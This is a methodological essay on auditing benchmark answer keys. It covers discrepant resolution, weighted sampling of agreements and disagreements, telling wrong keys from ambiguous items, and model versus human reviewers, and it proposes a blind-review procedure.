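The objection to discrepant resolution doesn't affect this result because the right answers were fixed in advance. A mistake that an expert and a challenger shared still counted as a mistake. However, about 84% of the hidden claims contained a deliberate error, so someone who simply became more suspicious of every claim would also have improved. The experts also returned to the same claims in each round, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. Finally, claims with a deliberate error have a definite answer, so the result provides little evidence about ambiguous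 ones.

Researchers can also use the hidden claims to measure how much the procedure inflates a challenger's score. Huang and colleagues report how often the experts and the challenger were right before and after an audit, and the totals match the first round. The counts below follow from their percentages if every verdict is treated as either "supported" or "unsupported".

| First challenger's score on the 143 hidden claims | |
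|---|---|
| Against the experts' original verdicts | 80/143 = 55.9% |
| Against the audited verdicts | 116/143 = 81.1% |
| Against the known answers | 104/143 = 72.7% |

The audited score is 8.4 points too high, but the original score was 16.8 points too low, so in this case the audit brought the estimate closer to the truth. The inflation came mainly from 16 claims that the experts and the challenger both got wrong, none of which the audit corrected. Experts also wrongly accepted the challenger's verdict on 4 claims, and on 8 others they kept their own wrong verdict when the challenger was right.

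The objection does apply to the comparison between fact-checking systems on the finished test. Huang and colleagues' own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, scored 83.4%, and the best rival scored 69.1%. Versions of DeepFact-Eval had challenged the answer key in two of the three rounds, while that rival had never challenged it. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, which is 14 points, but the key may have favoured DeepFact-Eval somewhat. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can fit a test to the tendencies of the systems that challenge it, and they plan a new expert review whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

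### Re-auditing other people's tests

Huang and colleagues also ran DeepFact-Eval on older fact-checking tests and reviewed the items where it disagreed with the answer key. Its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench, which contains claims from chatbot answers. They did not review the items where it agreed with the key, so these figures may be inflated.

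On SciFact, shared mistakes are probably the smaller problem. The verifier's answers differed from the key on 29 of 188 claims. If about 10% of the labels are wrong and the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to them, only about one of the 159 agreements would be a shared mistake.

How the researchers settled the disagreements matters more. In 12 of the 29 cases, they found the evidence stored with the claim didn't support its label. One claim, "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer", was labeled "true", but the stored evidence only ruled out a convincing link for common variants of the gene. Experts compared the two sides' evidence for the other 17 claims without knowing which side was which. They sided with the verifier on 4 and with the key on 6, and couldn't decide on 7. Huang and colleagues applied the verifier's 40% success rate in the 10 decided cases to all 17, which gave it about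 7 more correct answers.

The 178 correct answers therefore include 12 that the verifier was credited with because the evidence for the label was poor, and about 3 from claims that the experts couldn't settle. A label can be right even if the evidence stored with it is weak. Counting only the 4 clear wins in the blind comparison would give 163/188, or 86.7%, which is much closer to the original score.

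On Factcheck-Bench, the verifier disagreed with the answer key on 36 of 200 claims, and Huang and colleagues thought 32 of these disagreements were probably due to faulty labels. Counting all 32 as correct would raise the verifier's accuracy to 98%, so the reported 93.0% presumably counts only some of them.

Reviewing only the items a verifier appears to get wrong can give it credit for either answer to an ambiguous item. One disputed claim, "Lawson was first established in 1975", had the label "true", which is right for the Japanese company of that name. The verifier answered "false" because the brand goes back to an American dairy store in 1939, and the reviewers agreed. If the verifier had answered "true", it would have been marked correct without review.

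The reviewers found even more apparent faults in ExpertQA, a set of expert questions with chatbot answers. The verifier's verdicts differed from 90 of 200 labels, and when experts re-judged 30 of the disputed claims, they agreed with the verifier on 28. This is good evidence that many of the disputed labels were wrong. It is also a reason to check some of the 110 labels that matched the verifier's verdicts, because with that many errors among the labels, the verifier may well have made some of the same ones.

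### Why disputed items don't represent the whole test

Difficult cases alone can give a misleading picture of how reliable a key or a scorer is in general, as Crayton (2026) shows in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*. Crayton asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and used an automatic scorer to mark whether each response made an unsupported claim. Crayton then compared the scorer's marks with those of a separate language model, first on a sample with extra difficult responses and then on a balanced sample.

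The table gives the scorer's precision for three of the six prompt types. Precision here is the share of the responses flagged by the scorer that the other model also flagged.

| Prompt type | Difficult responses | Representative sample |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 66.7% | 95.8% |
| Authority | 63.3% | 96.6% |
| Spontaneous | 68.4% | 79.4% |

Across all prompt types, the scorer matched the other model on 80% of the responses in the difficult sample and 92% in the representative one. The precision figures come from small samples (95.8% is 23 out of 24), and many of their margins of error overlap. The reference labels also came from a model, not people. Even so, someone who saw only the difficult sample would have thought the scorer much worse than it was on typical responses.

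Part of the reason is that the scorer makes more mistakes on difficult responses. But precision also depends on how common unsupported claims are in the sample. A scorer that correctly classifies 90% of responses with an unsupported claim and 90% of those without one has a precision of 90% if half of the responses contain such a claim, but 69% if a fifth of them do. Adding difficult responses can also change that share.

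Crayton's difficult sample makes the scorer look worse than it is because it treats hard cases as typical. Discrepant resolution has the opposite bias, making a system look better than it is by assuming that every agreement is correct.

### Auditing agreements as well as disagreements

The remedy is to take a random sample of the agreements and another of the disagreements, review both, and weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose a model matches the key on 850 of 1,000 items. Reviewers find that the model is right on 97% of the agreements they sample and 60% of the disagreements. The estimated accuracy is then:

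(850 × 0.97 + 150 × 0.60) / 1,000 = 91.5%

A team that reviewed only the disagreements would assume all 850 agreements were right and report (850 + 90) / 1,000, or 94%. This is 2.5 points too high, but closer to the truth than the original score of 85%.

The team needs to weight each group by its share of the test. If it reviews 200 agreements and 100 disagreements, it will find that the model is right on about 194 and 60 of them, respectively. Adding these up without weights gives 254/300, or 84.7%, which is too low because disagreements make up a third of the sample but only 15% of the test.

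Reviewing 200 agreements and 100 disagreements gives a margin of error of about ±1.9 points for the 1,000 items, compared with about ±2.6 for a simple random sample of 300. This two-to-one split is close to the best one here. The disagreements are harder to predict, but there are so many more agreements that a small error in their rate has a large effect on the total. If the reviewers found no mistakes among the 200 agreements, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.5% of all the agreements were wrong. Reviewing only the disagreements would then inflate the score by at most about 1.3 points.

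The same method works for sensitivity. Hawkins and colleagues give an invented example with 3,000 specimens, in which a new test has an apparent sensitivity of 90%. They send 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results to a perfect resolver and weight the findings, which gives a sensitivity of 95.6%, plus or minus about 1.4 points. Resolving only the disputed specimens would have given 98.6%. They estimate that a plain random sample would need about 1,450 checks to reach the same precision, compared with 800 for their method.

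The calculation depends on the reviewers' accuracy, and seeing the model's answer may sway them. They also need a third verdict for items with no settled answer. Suppose 4% of the 850 agreements and 20% of the 150 disagreements are ambiguous, and the reviewers had counted all of these as right. There would be 34 ambiguous items among the agreements and 30 among the disagreements, so a team that read only the disagreements would miss more than half of them.

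The team can then report an upper score of 91.5%, which counts the 64 ambiguous items as right, and a lower score of 85.1%, which counts them as wrong. On the 936 items with a settled answer, the model's estimated accuracy is 90.9%.

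## Whether reviewers can tell a wrong key from a genuine ambiguity

Counting those 64 ambiguous items as right instead of wrong adds 6.4 points to the model's score, so the score depends heavily on which items reviewers call ambiguous. They may use the word for an item with two reasonable readings, or to excuse a system that got a clear item wrong.

All three remedies work less well if reviewers confuse a wrong key with a genuine ambiguity. Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 clear items correctly, and its developers wrongly call 30 of its 100 errors ambiguous. If they drop those 30 items, the score rises from 90% to 900/970, or 92.8%. If they accept either answer, it rises to 93%. If they leave the items alone and report a range, 93% is the top of that range. The opposite mistake is to treat an ambiguous item as having a wrong key and relabel it, so that every system that chose the other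 reading loses the mark.

### How TruthfulQA's authors checked their own key

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) describe *TruthfulQA*, a test of 817 questions about common misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They wrote the questions and reference answers, then asked two outside researchers to check them.

One researcher saw 100 random questions, each with one true and one false answer, and chose the answer that seemed true. These choices differed from the key on 7%. A second researcher answered 250 random questions with internet access but without seeing any reference answers, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers false.

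Lin and colleagues suspected real disagreement on 3–4% of the first outside researcher's questions and 2% of the second's. They attributed the rest of these disagreements to the researchers' mistakes, since both had spent less than two minutes per question. That is plausible, but Lin and colleagues had also written the key. Their judgment also affects the comparison with models, because they use the second researcher's 94% as the human score. If 2% of the answers were defensible, that score should arguably be 96%.

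After the check, Lin and colleagues reworded 43 questions, or 5.3% of the test, to make them less ambiguous. Without accounting for that improvement, they estimate that people who read the instructions would disagree with the key on 2–6% of questions. They doubt that this rate could fall below 0.5% on a test with informal, everyday questions.

The labels were still in dispute in 2025, when a critic wrote online that many were bad. One of the test's authors replied that the critic had pointed to only one question, agreed that its label was debatable, and accepted that the test contained some mistakes. The critic conceded the point about evidence but suggested leaving out contested and time-sensitive questions. The two positions may be closer than they sound, because a disagreement rate of 2–6% means 16 to 49 questions, which one person could call "many" and another normal for a test of this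 kind.

### Asking people to judge each other's reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from real differences of interpretation without having anyone make the final decision. Their raters decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

Four people labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. They could choose more than one label, and together they wrote 1,933 reasons. At least a month later, each person saw all the reasons for each pair, without names, and decided whether each one made sense. A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it later rejects their own reasons for it.

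In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two of the four raters chose "neutral" because the first sentence gives only a minimum price, and all four later accepted their reasons. Another rater chose "contradiction" because the text says 5 or 6 cents and not $5. That rater later rejected this reason, although two of the other three accepted it. The "contradiction" label is therefore an error by Weber-Genzel and colleagues' rule, but a majority vote of the other raters would have kept it.

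| | Reasons left | Different labels left | Labels per pair | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second round | 1,933 | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by the person who wrote them | 1,712 | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by at least two of the other three | 1,601 | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The raters later judged 129 of their 878 labels, or about 15%, to be errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that 188 of the pairs (37.6%) contained a self-identified error. This is more than the number of rejected labels, so it presumably includes pairs where someone withdrew a reason but kept the label. Neither figure is typical of ordinary data, because every pair came from a set that raters had already disagreed on. The rise in agreement is partly automatic, since the second round removes labels that people reject.

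Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked all 878 labels by how many of the other raters' judgements supported them. Of the 100 labels with the least support, 47 were errors that the raters who made them had withdrawn, about three times the number expected by chance. At least 42 were valid labels on pairs with several accepted answers, and at most 11 were valid labels on pairs with only one. When these trained reviewers doubted a valid label, it was therefore usually because the item was ambiguous.

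The crowd did worse than the human raters. When the labels were ranked by how rarely 100 crowd workers had chosen them, 35 of the top 100 were errors. GPT-4, which read the reasons, found 46, but it ranked the full list considerably less accurately than the human raters did. Reading a few reasons seems to help more than counting many votes, but the raters were also better trained than the crowd, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

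### What later work found in the same data

A rule based on people's second thoughts depends on how readily they reconsider their judgements. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) modelled the second-round judgements and found that whether a reason passed depended about as much on the person judging it as on the sentence pair. An average judge was estimated to accept about 91% of reasons on a typical pair, compared with about 76% for a judge one standard deviation stricter and about 97% for one a standard deviation more lenient. The size of this spread is uncertain because there were only four judges.

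The raters' odds of withdrawing a label were also about a third lower on ambiguous pairs than on other pairs. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* interprets this as a sign of coherent personal readings, which fits the view that the key should record disagreement. It may also be that a careless answer is easier to defend when the item is unclear. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) likewise found that the four raters used the labels in different proportions, so a test maker who replaced one of them could get a different set of errors.

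In *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025), language models replaced people in both rounds. Each of the four models could skip a label, but three gave reasons for all three labels on every pair, and the fourth nearly did. People had given reasons for an average of 1.76 labels per pair. A fluent reason from a model is therefore almost no evidence that a label is right.

The models also scored their own reasons too highly. One version of Llama gave its reasons an average score of 0.85 out of 1 when it rated them one at a time, but 0.65 when it rated them alongside its reasons for the other labels. The other three models showed the same pattern. After the models discarded their low-scoring reasons, their labels generally came closer to the distribution of 100 crowd workers' answers. Zuo and colleagues used models from 2024, and newer ones may be more selective, but showing competing reasons side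 by side takes little effort.

### Model reviewers and false alarms

Test makers increasingly use models to decide whether a key is wrong. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity tests with 48,662 questions. They flagged 1,140 questions on which most of the models they ran disagreed with the key. An automated checker that searches for evidence examined 998 of them.

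Of the 998 flags, the checker confirmed 238 (23.8%) as wrong keys, classified 653 (65.4%) as false alarms, and put the remaining 107 in neither group. Deleting every flagged question would have removed almost three sound questions for each one with a wrong key. Berriche and colleagues stress that 23.8% is the success rate of the flags, not the error rate of the tests. That rate also depends on the checker, which could share some of the models' mistakes.

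In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) ran a similar audit with three model reviewers on the test portion of HH-RLHF, a collection in which people chose the better of two chatbot responses. They measured the effect of similar labelled examples on the probability a model gave each stored choice, and flagged the 450 of 8,552 items where that effect was most unusual. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged item with the similar example that most undermined its label.

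Some errors are obvious. In one item, a user who has been drinking asks about driving home. The stored choice suggests trying to drive as a test, and the rejected response recommends taking a bus or an Uber.

Gemini marked the label as wrong for 31.5% of the flagged items and 18.4% of randomly chosen ones. The flags therefore find more suspicious items than random selection does, but the comparison can't show how many labels are wrong, because a reviewer that marks labels as wrong too readily would produce a high figure in both groups.

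Song and colleagues had Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same pairs. Any two of the three reviewers agreed on 60–68% of the pairs. Two reviewers who each marked 38% of the pairs as errors at random, matching Gemini's rate, would agree on about 53%. Gemini confirmed 191 errors, at least two reviewers confirmed 118, and all three confirmed only 38. Song and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how strict each model is about calling a label wrong, which was also the problem with the human judges in VariErr.

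The reviewers saw which response people had chosen, and no person checked their verdicts. They were instructed not to report a label if the choice was a toss-up, so an ambiguous item got the same verdict as a sound one. The audit therefore can't show how many of the unconfirmed items had no clear answer.

Models agree much more often when they only have to compare an answer with the key. In the cybersecurity audit, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same verdict on 99.6% of more than 400,000 model responses. This agreement doesn't justify trusting the same models to judge the key itself.

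### Opposite verdicts on what a check can settle

A reviewer who calls an item ambiguous has to decide that it has no settled answer, which is a different skill from answering it. Rhodes (2026) tested a closely related skill in *Not Self-Decidable* by having four models sort requirements into those a fixed check can settle, such as "logs are retained for twenty-four months", and those that need judgement, such as "the disclosure is adequate".

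On obvious cases, the models' labels agreed almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99. On 231 requirements taken from regulatory texts, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o classified 41 of these as ones a fixed check could settle, and Llama 3.1 classified 145 that way. Llama's 145 included all but 2 of GPT-4o's 41, so the two differed mostly in how readily they applied the label. On 73 rules for an AI agent, GPT-4o applied it more often than Llama, to 62 rules compared with 48. A tester therefore couldn't pick one model as the cautious reviewer for every test.

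Some models also gave inconsistent answers. When Rhodes put neutral wording around a requirement, GPT-4o changed its answer on 44% of the contested requirements and 7% of the clear ones. Claude Opus changed its answer on 33% and 5%, respectively. The other two models showed no clear difference on this test.

Rhodes argues that confident, opposite answers are a sign of bias rather than reasonable doubt. The experiment does not establish this, because the instructions offered only two labels and forbade hedging, so a model with serious doubts would have looked just as confident. In a smaller study, in which one person labelled 53 financial rules, the models did not err in opposite directions. All of them were too reluctant to say that a fixed check would be enough, although they disagreed with each other about as much as in the larger experiment.

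More detailed instructions raised agreement much more than accuracy. With a decision procedure and worked examples, the share of EU AI Act requirements on which the models disagreed fell from 65% to 34%. Across the regulatory texts, 71 requirements went from disputed to unanimous, but the unanimous answer was right on only 57.7% of them. Where the models had agreed from the start, they were right on 88.8%. A different but equally correct set of examples produced 75.9% instead of 57.7%. These figures are rough because the reference labels came from another model, but they suggest that agreement reached by rewriting instructions shouldn't be treated as proof that the answers are right.

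### The case for blind review

A reviewer who sees the system's answer first may agree with it for the wrong reasons. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a small but unusually clear example in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. They needed to check two automatic graders, one that classified sentences written by AI agents and one that classified short answers.

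One author labelled 120 items of each kind without seeing the grader's labels. The same author then reviewed only the disagreements, with the grader's label visible. A second person labelled everything and never saw the grader's labels.

| Labels compared | Agreement on sentences | Agreement on short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Author before review, grader | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Author after review, grader | 93.3% | 84.2% |
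| Author before review, second person | 95.8% | 80.0% |
| Author after review, second person | 93.3% | 95.8% |

On the sentences, the author changed 9 of 16 disputed labels, 8 of them to the grader's label. The author's labels then agreed more with the grader's but less with the second person's. On the short answers, the review increased the author's agreement with both. The author had misunderstood how to label 24 answers that consisted of the word "unknown", and the review exposed the mistake.

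Agreement with the grader rose in both cases, so only the second person's blind labels could show which review had improved the labels. The evidence is thin, since it concerns one reviewer and a net change of three sentences out of 120 in the unfavourable case. But blinding takes little effort, and Li and colleagues treat the blind labels as the real validation.

The experts in DeepFact judged many more of the hidden claims correctly after reading a challenger's evidence. Reviewers can still start blind if they record one label before reading the competing reasons and another afterwards, as long as the test maker keeps both sets of labels.

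### A procedure these results support

No study has tested all of the following steps together, but each addresses a problem described above.

1. **Fix the rule.** Before anyone knows the scores, the test maker writes down what will count as a wrong key and as an ambiguous item, and what will happen to each. Lin and colleagues did something similar when they graded models on TruthfulQA. They used 13 verbal labels, such as "mostly true", and set the score for each label in advance.
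2. **Hide the answers.** Reviewers get a mixture of disputed and undisputed items, without the key, the system's answer or any sign of which items are in dispute.
3. **Label independently.** At least three people answer "true", "false" or "unclear" and give a reason. Anyone who chooses "unclear" has to write down two readings and the answer that each one gives, or name the missing cutoff if the item is vague.
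4. **Judge the reasons.** Later, the same people see all the reasons side by side, without names, and accept or reject each one. If nobody defended the stored answer, a model can draft a reason for it.
5. **Apply the rule.** A reason survives if at least two people accept it, including its author if a reviewer wrote it. The key is wrong if the surviving reasons all support the other answer. The item is ambiguous if they support both answers on different readings, and vague if they only identify a missing cutoff. If no reason survives, the item is unresolved, and the test maker reports it separately.

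Requiring reviewers to write out two readings makes it harder to excuse a wrong key as ambiguous. A reviewer can easily write two for "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", but would struggle with "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". The procedure still fails if all the reviewers share a misconception, and it takes time. Each rater in VariErr spent about 41 hours on 500 pairs, or about five minutes each. At that rate, three people would need about 86 hours in total to review the 200 agreements and 150 disagreements of a 1,000-item test.

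Researchers could test the procedure with items whose status they know in advance: clear items with correct keys, clear items with reversed keys, and ambiguous items made by deleting a necessary detail, such as "measured from sea level" in a statement about the tallest mountain. They would randomly assign reviewers to work blind, to see a system answer that matches the key, or to see one that conflicts with it.

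The main measure would be how often reviewers call a clear item with a correct key "ambiguous". If they use the word as an excuse, they should use it more often when the system's answer conflicts with the key. About 200 verdicts per group would usually be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 20%, though somewhat more would be needed if each reviewer judges many items. The researchers would also count how many reversed keys and ambiguous items each group identified correctly before and after reading the other reviewers' reasons. If reading the reasons doesn't improve those counts, test makers could skip that round and save more than a third of the reviewers' time.
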